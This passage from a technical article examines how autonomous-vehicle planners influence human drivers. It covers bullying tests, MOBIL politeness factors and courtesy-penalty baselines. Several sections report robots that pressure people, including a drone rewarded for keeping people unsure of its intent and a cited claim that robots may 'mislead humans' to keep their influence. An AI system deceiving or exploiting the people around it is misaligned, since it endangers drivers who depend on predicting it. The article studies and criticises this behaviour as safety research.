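$$\phi' = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, \phi)$$

The human's action $a_H$ depends on the state of the road $s$ and her current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. The function $g_s$ gives her next strategy $z'$ after the vehicle's action $a_R$. Her reaction depends on rules $\phi$, such as "slow down if the car merges." The function $g_l$ describes how those rules change, perhaps to "speed up if the car merges" after several bad experiences. The planner can't observe $z$ or $\phi$ directly, so it keeps probabilities for each and updates them from her driving. It then searches for actions that will keep working in later encounters.

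The first test used simulated drivers. A simulated driver became more aggressive if the automated car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, and she became defensive again after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the adaptive planner slowed the drivers more than ordinary leader-follower planning did and had fewer collisions.

In the later study, 20 people each drove 180 trials on a simulated highway and at an intersection, with 30 trials per planner in each setting. The three planners were ordinary leader-follower planning, the same method with random noise added to its actions, and the adaptive method. All three used the reward for slowing the human driver.

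In both settings, the adaptive planner held people back more than either alternative did ($p<0.001$). At the intersection, it could still cross in front of a driver after 30 encounters, and it had fewer collisions than the other two. On the highway, it had about as many collisions as the noisy planner. Participants found the adaptive car harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

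The car was rewarded for slowing people, so it succeeded at their expense. The study shows that a planner can keep up this pressure, but not that an ordinary driving reward would lead to it.

An experiment with a flying drone comes closer to that. The drone repeatedly crossed the path of 11 people who were carrying blocks across a room. It was rewarded for its own speed and penalized for collisions. One version also got a bonus for keeping people unsure of what it was trying to do, and it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 encounters with each version, people yielded more to this less predictable drone, and it spent significantly less time backing away than a version using ordinary leader-follower planning.

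Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that robots may "mislead humans" to keep their influence, for example by making a person less sure whether the robot's objective includes avoiding a collision. On a road, that would itself be a serious harm to other drivers, who need to predict what the car will do to stay safe around it.

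### Why some influence is worth having

Banning all influence on human drivers would make the outcome worse in the merge example. Even the larger gap requires the follower to ease off, so the vehicle would have to wait at the end of the ramp, which causes the most total delay. In dense traffic, there may be no gap unless someone makes one. Sagheb and colleagues also point out that people may drive more aggressively around a car that always yields.

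Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that planners of this kind are more assertive and efficient, and in many settings safer. Some influence directly benefits the other driver. In one simulated maneuver from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the automated car changes lanes and then slows down to open a gap for a human driver to follow. In another, the car estimates how fast the driver behind wants to go. If she wants to go faster than a cutoff (23 m/s in the simulation), the car brakes to block her so that she moves into the widest gap in the next lane. She may be better off there, but only if that lane is faster.

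Influence could also let a road carry more cars. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, start from the assumption that automated cars can follow one another closely, in groups called platoons. If $L$ is the length of a car, $h$ the normal gap, $\bar h$ the shorter gap within a platoon and $\alpha$ the share of cars that are automated, then the average road space per car is

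$$L + \alpha^2 \bar h + (1-\alpha^2)h$$

when the cars are in random order, because only an automated car behind another automated car can use the short gap. If all the automated cars are together, the space falls to

$$L + \alpha \bar h + (1-\alpha)h$$

Lazar and colleagues use $L=4$, $h=30$ and $\bar h=11$ as a realistic case, presumably in meters. If half the cars are automated, grouping them cuts the space per car from 29.25 to 24.5 meters, so a kilometer of lane holds about 41 cars instead of 34. With these values, grouping can raise capacity by at most about 20%, and with any values it can at most double it. Under a standard formula in which congestion delay grows with the fourth power of traffic relative to capacity, a 20% gain would cut that delay by about half.

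To group themselves, the automated cars have to move human drivers out of the way. If an automated car in a lane meant only for automated cars has a human driver behind it, it slows down until she moves right. Its reward includes a term for getting her to change lanes. Lazar and colleagues simulated this with 20 vehicles on a two-lane road, and capacity rose toward the theoretical limit. But the human drivers were simulated too, and each automated car considered its effect on only one of them at a time.

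Traffic as a whole could benefit, but the calculation measures cars per kilometer, not the effect on the driver behind the braking car. She may lose time and have to make an unwanted lane change. A shorter average journey could justify a small loss like this, but braking hard enough to endanger her would be much harder to justify.

Influencing human drivers is hardest to justify when the planner depends on a response it can't be sure of. The model in the 2016 work came from one driver, and Sadigh notes that not all drivers act the same. A distracted driver, or one who has learned to resist, may not leave the expected gap. The benefits also tend to fade as people adapt, and the methods that preserve them made the robots harder to predict. It makes sense for a designer to allow influence in general and test each kind of encounter for bullying.

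### A practical test for bullying

The test starts by measuring the planner's gain. It runs the planner once with its normal model of human responses and once with a fixed forecast in which the human doesn't react to the vehicle. It then tries both plans against the same reactive drivers and compares the planner's rewards and the other drivers' losses. In the merge example, switching from the fixed forecast to the responsive model saves the vehicle two seconds and delays the follower by three more.

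When a learned policy has no separate response model to switch off, a designer can train it twice, once among drivers who yield readily and once among drivers who mostly hold their speed. If the first version cuts in much more often, it has probably learned to take advantage of yielding.

When the planner gains, four questions help separate bullying from ordinary driving. For example, suppose the follower is driving at 25 m/s, and the automated vehicle merges either 8 or 24 meters ahead of her at 19 m/s, then speeds up by 1 m/s every second.

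| Question | Cut in, 8 m ahead | Larger gap, 24 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Who had priority? | The follower | The follower |
| What did she lose? | 4 s, with hard braking | 1 s, with little or no braking |
| Was yielding her only safe choice? | Yes, unless she could change lanes | No |
| Does the plan work if she doesn't yield? | No, they collide | Yes, with 6 m to spare |

Who has priority has to be judged by the local traffic rules, because the vehicle's reward and its model of the human may both omit it. A driver on the highway normally has priority over one joining it. Where two lanes narrow into one, it may be unclear who should go first, and the other three questions then matter more.

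To measure the other driver's loss, the designer should record delay, the hardest braking and the smallest gap, since a driver who is delayed only briefly can still be frightened. Under a literal reading of the definition, even the larger gap would count as bullying, because the follower had priority and lost a second. A usable test therefore needs a threshold, such as one second of delay and 2 m/s² of braking. The threshold is a judgment about how much drivers can reasonably ask of one another, and the designer should set it before seeing the results. If the planner often exceeds it, one remedy is a courtesy term like the one Sun and colleagues added.

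**Choice.** Try each of the other driver's options in simulation: holding her speed, changing lanes, speeding up and braking. If she holds her speed, the gap shrinks until the vehicle reaches 25 m/s. With a speed difference $\Delta v$ and an acceleration $a$, it shrinks by

$$\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a} = \frac{6^2}{2 \times 1} = 18 \text{ meters}$$

With a 24-meter gap, 6 meters remain. She would probably ease off for a more comfortable distance, but she wouldn't crash if she didn't. With an 8-meter gap, she has to brake to avoid contact. If she takes one second to react, only 2.5 meters are left and she is still closing at 5 m/s, so she must brake at 4 m/s² or more.

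In the failure-to-yield test, the designer runs the plan against a driver who reacts late, holds her speed or speeds up. If she takes 1.5 seconds instead of one to react to the cut-in, about 12 centimeters of the gap remain when she starts to brake, and a crash is unavoidable. The plan passes only if the automated vehicle can still back out or complete the merge safely.

Sadigh describes a more systematic version of this last check. An algorithm searches for human actions that stay within a set distance of the learned model but still lead to a collision. A separate procedure estimates how large that distance should be by asking individual people about driving scenarios. The search can find dangerous responses that a designer wouldn't think to try, but it covers only drivers whose behavior is reasonably close to the model.

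A planner can also test whether someone is likely to yield. In Sadigh's work, a car may nudge toward the next lane to see whether the driver there is paying attention, then complete the merge or return to its own lane. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that such probing estimated drivers' characteristics significantly better than passive observation did. In Sadigh's 2020 account, the car avoids the merge if it senses that the human is distracted. These designs do better on the fourth question, but being able to back out doesn't settle the third. If the nudge looks like a real cut-in, the other driver may brake hard because she can't know that the car would retreat.

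The answers to the same four questions differ among the maneuvers that planners have found. Backing up at an intersection lets the human go first, so she loses nothing. It could still harm someone else, and Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016) notes that backing up would not be the right move if it posed a collision risk. The lane-clearing cars of Lazar and colleagues are harder to judge. If such a car slows gently, the driver behind can safely stay in her lane, but she loses time whether she stays or moves. If it brakes sharply while another car is beside her, her only safe choice is to brake too, and the maneuver is bullying even if it raises the road's capacity.

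## Adding a politeness factor to lane-change decisions

A planner that benefits from making other drivers brake will keep making them brake unless its decisions take their braking into account. The simplest way to do this comes from MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), a traffic simulation rule for deciding when a simulated driver changes lanes. Arne Kesting, Martin Treiber and Dirk Helbing published it in 2007. Automated vehicles can use the rule too, and *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) builds a planner for connected vehicles on it.

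### Two conditions for changing lanes

The rule involves three vehicles: the one that might change lanes, the old follower (the vehicle directly behind it now) and the new follower (the vehicle that would be directly behind it in the other lane). A car-following model, a formula for how a driver speeds up or brakes behind the car ahead, gives two accelerations for each vehicle. These are $a_c$, $a_o$ and $a_n$ if the first vehicle stays in its lane, and $\tilde a_c$, $\tilde a_o$ and $\tilde a_n$ just after it changes lanes.

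Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give two conditions that must both hold. The safety condition limits how hard the new follower has to brake:

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

In *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008), Kesting, Treiber and Helbing put $b_{\text{safe}}$ at about 4 m/s². The incentive condition compares gains and losses:

$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,\big(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o\big) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

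The first difference is the vehicle's own gain. The bracketed term is the two followers' net gain, which is negative if they lose overall, and the politeness factor $p$ weights it. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes for trivial gains.

Suppose a change would gain the vehicle 0.6 m/s², cost the new follower 0.9 and gain the old follower 0.3, with a threshold of 0.1. The left side is then $0.6 - 0.6p$, so the vehicle changes lanes if

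$$p < \frac{0.6 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.3} \approx 0.83$$

| Politeness factor | Left side, m/s² | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.9 | Change |
| 0 | 0.6 | Change |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Change |
| 1 | 0.0 | Stay |

A politeness factor of zero makes the vehicle selfish, and a factor of one gives each follower's acceleration the same weight as the vehicle's own, much as an SVO of 45 degrees weighs two rewards equally. A negative factor counts other people's losses as gains, which *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) classes as aggressiveness. With a factor of −0.5, the vehicle in the example would change lanes even if it lost 0.1 m/s² of acceleration by doing so, because the followers would lose more. A designer has no good reason to give an automated vehicle a negative factor.

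The threshold also affects the outcome. For countries where drivers must keep right, Treiber and Kesting add a bias to it that makes moving left harder. A bias of 0.2 m/s² would lower the break-even politeness factor in the example from 0.83 to 0.5.

The safety condition is the same for every value of $p$, and it allows hard braking. At $p = 0$, a vehicle that gains 0.2 m/s² may change lanes even if this makes a new follower travelling at a steady speed brake at 3.9 m/s². Even a small politeness factor prevents changes like this. If the old follower is unaffected, a factor of 0.2 raises the gain the vehicle needs to 0.88 m/s², and a factor of one raises it to 4 m/s².

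Kesting and colleagues apply the incentive condition, which contains the politeness factor $p$, only to discretionary lane changes, the ones drivers make to improve their own progress. A vehicle on a ramp has to merge, so only the safety condition protects the follower in the merge example. Lowering $b_{\text{safe}}$ for merges would protect her better than raising $p$.

### Predicting the follower's loss

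MOBIL uses a predicted loss, so its courtesy depends on the car-following model. Kesting and colleagues use the IDM, the formula behind nuPlan's reactive traffic. It gives a driver's acceleration as

$$a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is her speed, $v_0$ her desired speed, $s$ the gap ahead of her and $\Delta v$ how fast she is closing it. Her desired gap, $s^*$, depends on her minimum gap $s_0$, her preferred time gap $T$, her maximum acceleration $a$ and her comfortable braking $b$. For a normal driver on a freeway, Kesting and colleagues use $v_0 = 120$ km/h, $s_0 = 2$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a = 1.4$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s².

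In the merge example with the larger gap, the vehicle enters at 19 m/s, 24 meters ahead of a follower driving at 25 m/s. The formula gives her a desired gap of 84 meters and predicts that she will brake at about 16 m/s², which is more than ordinary brakes can do, so the safety condition forbids the merge. Yet she could hold her speed and still have 6 meters to spare, because the vehicle is speeding up. The IDM does not account for the leading car's acceleration. The safety condition would require a gap of about 45 meters in this case, compared with 21 meters if both cars were driving at 25 m/s.

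Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that IDM drivers overreact to the small gaps that cut-ins create, and point to a modified version that corrects this. The overreaction affects the choice of the politeness factor $p$ as well as safety, because a model that doubles every follower's loss has the same effect as doubling $p$. A designer should compare the predicted braking with recorded human responses before adjusting $p$.

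### Making way for a tailgater

A polite vehicle can also move out of the old follower's way because the follower would gain from it. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* presents this as a feature, since it lets a "pushy" driver get a slower one ahead to move over.

Suppose the vehicle and the car behind it are both driving at 25 m/s, the road ahead is clear, and nobody is behind in the next lane. The vehicle would incur a penalty of 0.4 m/s² for moving over. The driver behind has the values Kesting and colleagues give an aggressive driver, including a one-second time gap, so she wants a gap of 26 meters. If the vehicle moves, she no longer has a car ahead, and her acceleration increases by $2(26/s)^2$ m/s², where $s$ is her current gap in meters.

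| Her gap to the vehicle | Her gain | Left side with $p = 0.2$ | Decision, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 m | 2.0 m/s² | 0.0 m/s² | Stay |
| 20 m | 3.4 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² | Move over |

Making way for a faster driver is often polite, and on some roads the law requires it. But in this example, the automated vehicle makes way because the driver behind it moves 6 meters closer, and people who often meet such vehicles could learn to do this on purpose. One remedy is to calculate the driver's gain from the lane change as if she were keeping the distance she normally wants, so that driving closer doesn't increase it.

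### Which value to use

Kesting and colleagues saw realistic lane changes in their simulations with politeness factors of about 0.2 or more. Modelers typically choose a factor between 0 and 0.5, and the vehicle in the first example changes lanes at any value in that range.

Politeness may help traffic flow, because a positive factor prevents lane changes that obstruct others for a marginal gain. Treiber and Kesting note that lane changes disturb traffic and can start a jam without any other trigger. However, *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), a simulation study that sets $p = 1$, reports that the factor made no difference to the underlying transition at which disabled vehicles block the road.

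Values fitted to real drivers would be a better guide, but they are hard to get. TU Delft's *Lateral driving behaviour*, a set of lecture slides, explains why: observers can see a lane change but not the reasoning behind it. Suppose a driver gives up 0.3 m/s² of acceleration to change lanes and reduces the new follower's by 0.5 m/s². With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², only a politeness factor below −0.8 can explain the choice, so a fitting procedure would classify her as malicious, even though she may just have needed the next exit.

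Taguiam, Pacson and Palmiano (2019) calibrated the politeness factor for drivers in the Philippines and concluded that its sign does not always show whether a driver intends to disadvantage or help others. A factor copied from human data into an automated vehicle could therefore reflect drivers' habits, errors and missing information as well as their consideration for others.

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, chose not to fit the politeness factor. Their drone recordings covered about 110,000 vehicles on German highways but only around 14,000 lane changes, of which 5,600 were complete within the recorded area. MOBIL also needs a car-following model, which itself has to be fitted, so errors in one would carry over into the other. They instead drew each simulated driver's factor from an assumed distribution in which values near zero are the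 most common. *Highway Mobility and Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks in NS-3* (2010) likewise adopts suggested parameters. A designer who finds a politeness factor in published code should probably treat it as a guess until its source shows otherwise.

### Turning the rule into a reward term

A designer can carry the same idea into a learned policy by adding the followers' weighted gain to the reward whenever the vehicle changes lanes:

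$$r = r_{\text{ego}} + p\,\big(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o\big)$$

The simulator supplies only the accelerations that actually occur, so the designer has to use a car-following model to calculate the ones that would have occurred without the lane change.

It is tempting to skip that calculation and reward the followers' actual accelerations at every step. But over a whole drive, a car's accelerations add up to its change in speed:

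$$\sum_t a_t\,\Delta t = v_{\text{end}} - v_{\text{start}}$$

If a follower brakes from 25 to 15 m/s and later returns to 25 m/s, she adds zero to this reward, as if she had never braked. The reward by Bin Mohaya and Seiler avoids this by penalizing the size of each acceleration, whatever its sign. Penalizing only braking would also work, and the automated vehicle would then not be penalized when she speeds up again.

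MOBIL can also work alongside a learned policy without entering its reward. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the rule to judge whether lane changes are safe, with a factor of 1 for vehicles to the side and 0.5 for vehicles behind. The values came from heuristics about safety and performance. If the larger factor applies to the new follower, the left side in the first example becomes

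$$0.6 - 1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = -0.15$$

and the vehicle stays in its lane. With a single factor of 0.5 it would have changed. Separate factors are useful because causing one driver a loss seems worse than failing to give another driver a gain of the same size.

### Training among polite or impolite drivers

The politeness of the simulated drivers around the vehicle also matters, because the policy learns from how they behave. Treiber and Kesting observe that most other lane-change models amount to $p = 0$. A designer who accepts a simulator's default settings may therefore be training the policy among drivers who ignore how their lane changes affect others.

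The commercial simulator Vissim has no equivalent setting. According to PTV Group's *Applications and driving behavior parameters of lane changing*, users cannot set the aggressiveness of discretionary lane changes directly, though they can influence it through the safety distance. Vissim models another kind of courtesy, in which a driver brakes to let someone into her lane. PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter Lane change behavior* gives a default limit of 3 m/s² for this braking, and the driver does not cooperate if she would have to brake harder. MOBIL does not model this kind of courtesy, because its politeness factor applies only to the driver who is changing lanes. A simulated driver with $p = 1$ may therefore never give way to a merging car, which is Wang and colleagues' example of courtesy.

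A policy could learn bad habits if $p$ is set too low or too high. Among selfish drivers, a vehicle that leaves a comfortable gap keeps losing it to cars that cut in, so it may learn to follow too closely. Among very polite drivers, it may learn to tailgate so that cars ahead move over. If the simulated drivers follow the IDM, they brake for cut-ins at every politeness setting, so lowering $p$ does not expose the policy to followers who refuse to yield.

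Jiang and colleagues show that the choice of simulated drivers affects how well a trained policy performs. They trained policies in highway-env, an open-source simulator, on a three-lane road with 20 vehicles. Each policy drove among one of eight driver models: three that combined MOBIL with a car-following formula, three learned from the German recordings and two that accelerated at random. They then tested every policy among all eight. Among IDM drivers, the policy trained with IDM drivers earned an average reward of 26.9, but policies trained with five of the other models earned more. Training a policy among the drivers it is expected to meet therefore does not guarantee the best policy.

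The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of politeness, because all three MOBIL models drew their politeness factors from the same distribution. The reward was based on speed, avoiding collisions and keeping right, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean an easier drive for others. A designer could isolate the effect for a particular policy by training a separate version among drivers with factors of 0, 0.3 and 1, then testing each version in all three settings and recording the followers' braking as well as the reward.

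### Losses that MOBIL misses

MOBIL compares accelerations at a single moment, so it treats a 0.9 m/s² loss of acceleration the same whether it lasts one second and leaves the follower 0.9 m/s slower, or lasts ten seconds and leaves the follower 9 m/s slower. Penalties over a whole planned trajectory can distinguish these cases.

Adding the two followers' gains together also lets one follower's gain cancel the other's loss. If the new follower has to brake at 3 m/s² and the old follower gains 3 m/s², the bracket is zero, and the vehicle changes lanes for a gain of 0.2 m/s² whatever its politeness factor. Counting only losses would prevent this, but the rule would then ignore the benefit of moving out of someone's way.

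The politeness factor gives no weight to drivers farther back, though they may lose the most. When the new follower brakes, the next driver back may have to brake as well, and in dense traffic the disturbance can grow into a jam. Treiber and Kesting point out that such a jam takes several minutes to develop, so the driver who sets it off does not get caught in it and probably never learns of it.

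## Penalizing inconvenience: whose losses count and against what baseline

The courtesy term that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2018 covers a whole planned stretch of driving, unlike the politeness factor. It penalizes only losses relative to a baseline. Before setting a weight, the designer therefore has to choose the baseline and whose losses to count, and either choice can reverse what the vehicle does.

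### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues start from leader-follower planning. For each plan, the human driver's predicted response also gives her cost $C_H$, a single number that combines her speed, comfort, safety and distance from her goal. The planner then minimizes

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{self}}$ is the vehicle's own cost, $C_H^{\text{base}}$ is the lowest cost she could have had in the baseline, and $\lambda$ is the weight on courtesy. If a plan leaves her with a cost of 8 and the baseline is 3, the penalty is $5\lambda$. If her cost is 2, the penalty is zero, and the vehicle gets no bonus for the improvement.

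Adding her whole cost, $\lambda C_H$, would be simpler. Sun and colleagues object that this would penalize the vehicle for costs it did not cause, which might make it too cautious. They also cite prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. If that is right, avoiding a new inconvenience matters more to the other driver than receiving a favor.

For a planner that compares plans from the same starting point, a cost that another road user bears whatever the vehicle does adds the same amount to every plan, so it can't change which plan the planner chooses. This weakens the objection about costs the vehicle did not cause, at least for such planners. Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the choice either, but flooring the result at zero can.

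Suppose a driver behind the vehicle has a cost of 6, and the vehicle could reduce it to 2 by pulling over, at a cost of 3 to itself. If the vehicle adds her whole cost to its own with a weight of 1, the total is 6 for driving on and 5 for pulling over, so it pulls over. If it counts only her cost above a baseline of 6, with a floor at zero, the total is 0 for driving on and 3 for pulling over, so it drives on. With the floor, the vehicle is penalized for imposing on her but gets no credit for doing her a favor.

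### Three baselines for a right turn

Sun and colleagues compare three baselines:

- **Absent:** the automated vehicle is not on the road.
- **Helpful:** the vehicle does whatever suits the human driver best.
- **Continuing:** the vehicle keeps doing what it was just doing, such as holding its speed.

In the simulated lane change, all three baselines lead to the same behavior, because the human only wants to hold her speed and could do so under each one. The baselines differ when she is turning right and the vehicle is approaching from her left. The costs below are invented, and the weight is 1.

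| Plan | Vehicle's own cost | Human's cost | Score if the baseline is 3 (absent or helpful) | Score if the baseline is 8 (continuing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 2 | 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Yield | 5 | 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

If the vehicle were absent or helpful, she could turn immediately at a cost of 3. The vehicle would add 5 to that by going first, so it yields. If the vehicle were continuing, she would have to slow down anyway, at a cost of 8. The vehicle then adds nothing by going first, so it does. The simulations by Sun and colleagues showed the same pattern.

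A higher weight can't make up for the wrong baseline. With a baseline of 3, the vehicle yields at any weight above 0.6, but with a baseline of 8 it never yields, because the weight multiplies a loss of zero.

### Choosing among the baselines

The absent baseline, which assumes the vehicle is not on the road, is easy to explain. Psarou and colleagues use it to calculate the externality of a route choice, with no floor at zero, so time saved for one driver offsets time lost by another. But on a busy road, almost every car slows someone down by being there. Suppose the vehicle drives at the speed limit of 25 m/s and the driver behind would like to go 30 m/s. She loses 6.7 seconds per kilometer compared with an empty road, and the vehicle is penalized for this although it did nothing wrong. If the penalty had a high enough weight, the vehicle would earn a higher reward by speeding or pulling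 over.

A fixed reference can avoid that problem. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (Ozkan and Ma, 2021) penalizes the squared difference between the following driver's speed and the speed limit, so holding the driver to the limit doesn't count as a loss. However, the automated vehicle is also penalized when slow traffic ahead holds both of them up. In simulation, the most courteous version followed the car ahead at an average of 1.29 seconds instead of 1.62, and the human followed the automated vehicle at 1.08 seconds instead of 2.17.

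Ozkan and Ma count the shorter gaps as better traffic flow and suggest that drivers may come to trust a courteous vehicle more. But the follower was a computer model that could not develop trust. A designer who counts a smaller safety margin as a loss would also consider the follower worse off in that respect. The courtesy term measured only the follower's speed, so it could not account for the smaller margin.

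The absent baseline can also miss delays that several automated vehicles cause together. If two of them crawl one behind the other on a single-lane road, removing either one leaves the vehicle behind them just as slow, so neither is penalized. Sun and colleagues avoid this by treating all the automated cars under the same control as one.

The absent baseline can also take a lot of computing. Psarou and colleagues run one extra simulation for every automated vehicle on every simulated day, or more than four million runs for about 414 vehicles over 10,000 days. They also tried calculating the externality only for the 40% of vehicles whose choices affected traffic most. This took about 2.5 million runs, including those used to identify the vehicles, and kept 68% of the benefit to human drivers. A planner that looks one second ahead at one driver solves a much smaller problem.

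With the helpful baseline, no plan can leave the human better off than the baseline, so the floor never takes effect. The planner therefore makes the same choices as if it penalized her total cost, which gives it a reason to help her even at other people's expense. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane, a human was approaching in the opposite lane, and a third car was following the automated one. With a high courtesy weight, the automated car backed up to block the third car until the human had passed, a maneuver that Sun and colleagues acknowledge may not be practical on real roads. The reward counted only the human's losses, so it did not penalize blocking the third car. With the absent baseline, the third car might have pulled out in front of her anyway, in which case the automated car would have had less reason to block it.

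The continuing baseline can leave aggression unpenalized once it has begun. The planner in these simulations looks one second ahead. Suppose the vehicle speeds up three seconds before it reaches an intersection, and a human driver has to brake two seconds later. When the vehicle speeds up, her braking is too far ahead for the planner to count. By the time her braking is within one second, the higher speed is part of the baseline, so the vehicle is never penalized for speeding up.

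Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied the more general problem of penalizing a learning system for disrupting its surroundings, and found the same weakness. They tested penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. A penalty misses delayed effects if it compares the current situation with one where the system did nothing at its last step. They propose projecting both situations forward before comparing them. For a car, the projection should cover at least the time the other driver needs to react and brake.

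Krakovna and colleagues also point out that "doing nothing" is a poor baseline for a car on a winding road because it leads to a crash, which makes a lesser harm such as spilled coffee seem negligible. The continuing baseline has the same problem if it means holding the steering wheel still. On a bend, that might take the vehicle into the oncoming lane, and almost any real maneuver would look courteous by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using road-following as the baseline instead.

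### Using right of way to set the baseline

None of the three baselines depends on who had priority, although priority seems the most natural guide to what a driver can expect. If the human in the right-turn example is leaving a side road with a yield sign, she would normally have to wait, so a baseline of 8 is reasonable. At an unmarked intersection where traffic from the right goes first, she has priority over the vehicle, so the baseline should be 3.

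A designer could therefore define the baseline as a vehicle that uses its own right of way and respects everyone else's. The delay to the driver who wants to do 30 m/s behind a vehicle at the speed limit would then not count as a loss. This baseline requires a reliable reading of signs and local rules, and it does not help much where priority is unclear.

Philosophical work on harm supports letting the baseline vary. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose, roughly, that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than a default. The default may depend on the context, and people may disagree about it.

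Beckers and colleagues give the example of an automated car that detects a stationary car on a highway, eight seconds ahead. An alert would give the automated car's driver, Bob, ten seconds to respond, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob is better off than if the car had done nothing and hit the stationary car. But he says that he could have steered around it if the car had alerted him, and compared with that he is worse off. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition turns such a dispute into a disagreement about which default to use for comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) also defines harm relative to a default action. A designer should state the baseline as openly as the weight, since people affected by the vehicle may object to either.

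### Tests of the courtesy term

Sun and colleagues first tested the term in simulation, on a road one-tenth of normal size. In the lane change, the courteous car left more room, and when the human driver started out slightly faster, it merged behind her instead of ahead. In another test, the automated car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming human driver. The selfish version turned immediately and made her brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection until she had passed.

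The planner in these tests had access to the simulated human's cost function. The results therefore show that the term works as intended when the model of the human is right, but real drivers might respond differently.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues used recorded human driving to test whether people are courteous in this sense. They took 153 left lane changes from Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and used 100 of them to learn two cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning. One covered only the driver's own concerns: speed, comfort, reaching the target lane and distance from surrounding cars. The other added the courtesy term. The researchers then used each cost function to plan paths for the remaining 53 lane changes and compared these with the paths the human drivers took.

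An extra term will usually improve the fit to the training data, so the 53 test cases matter more. In those cases, the paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the human paths on average and left a larger gap for the driver behind. This is reasonable evidence that drivers on that road behaved as if they cared about the costs to the driver behind. Some may have been protecting themselves, since a larger gap also reduces the risk of being hit from behind. But the selfish cost function already included distance from surrounding cars, which should account for part of that motive.

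The experiment is less informative about how courteous an automated vehicle should be. Sun and colleagues note that designers may not want vehicles to imitate human drivers. The learned courtesy weight is also hard to transfer to another reward. Adding the courtesy term reduced the learned weight on speed from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on the driver's own comfort from 580 to 67,000, so the courtesy weight makes sense only alongside the others.

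### Penalizing changes in behavior

A later version charges the vehicle for changing what the other driver does, whether or not her cost goes up. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, predict a probability for each action $u$ she might take, with higher-reward actions more likely. Let $P_0$ be these probabilities if the vehicle is absent and $P_1$ the probabilities given the vehicle's plan. The courtesy reward is

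$$e^{-D}, \qquad D = \sum_u P_0(u) \ln \frac{P_0(u)}{P_1(u)}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the vehicle's plan changes nothing, $D$ is zero and the courtesy reward is 1.

Suppose that on an empty road, the follower in the merge example would hold her speed with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1.

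| Vehicle's plan | She holds her speed | She brakes | Courtesy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Merge into a larger gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Cut in | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

This version has the advantage of counting an increase in the chance that she brakes, even when she will probably hold her speed. A planner that models only her single best response would leave that increase out.

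But the formula does not measure how bad each action is for her. Suppose that on an empty road she holds her speed with probability 0.8 and brakes gently or hard with probability 0.1 each. The courtesy reward is 0.23 whether a plan swaps the probability of holding her speed with that of braking gently or with that of braking hard.

The formula also penalizes welcome changes. If the vehicle holds back other traffic so that a driver can merge sooner, she behaves differently than she would if the vehicle were absent, and the vehicle loses reward for helping her. Krakovna and colleagues note a similar drawback in their own setting, where penalizing every change can hinder useful changes more than penalizing only losses does. For a designer who wants to prevent harm, the version based on added cost seems the better starting point, perhaps averaged over the driver's possible responses.

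Wang, Sun and colleagues tested the behavior-change version in a simulated roundabout with two automated cars. When the entering car optimized only for courtesy, the average distance between the cars was 10.3 meters, compared with 8.7 when it optimized only for its own interests. The encounter was also slightly shorter, at 4.4 seconds instead of 4.6. An entering car that was already ahead showed courtesy by speeding up rather than yielding, which left more room behind it. The test conditions were favorable because the other car had exact information about the entering car's plans.

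They also analyzed 219 pairs of human drivers at three real roundabouts. For each driver, they estimated the weights on self-interest, courtesy and "confidence," a preference for situations in which the other driver is predictable. Compared with assuming that everyone was selfish, using these individual estimates reduced the error in predictions one second ahead by 19% for entering drivers, but by only 3% for drivers already in the roundabout. For both groups, assuming that everyone cared only about courtesy gave worse predictions than assuming that everyone was selfish.

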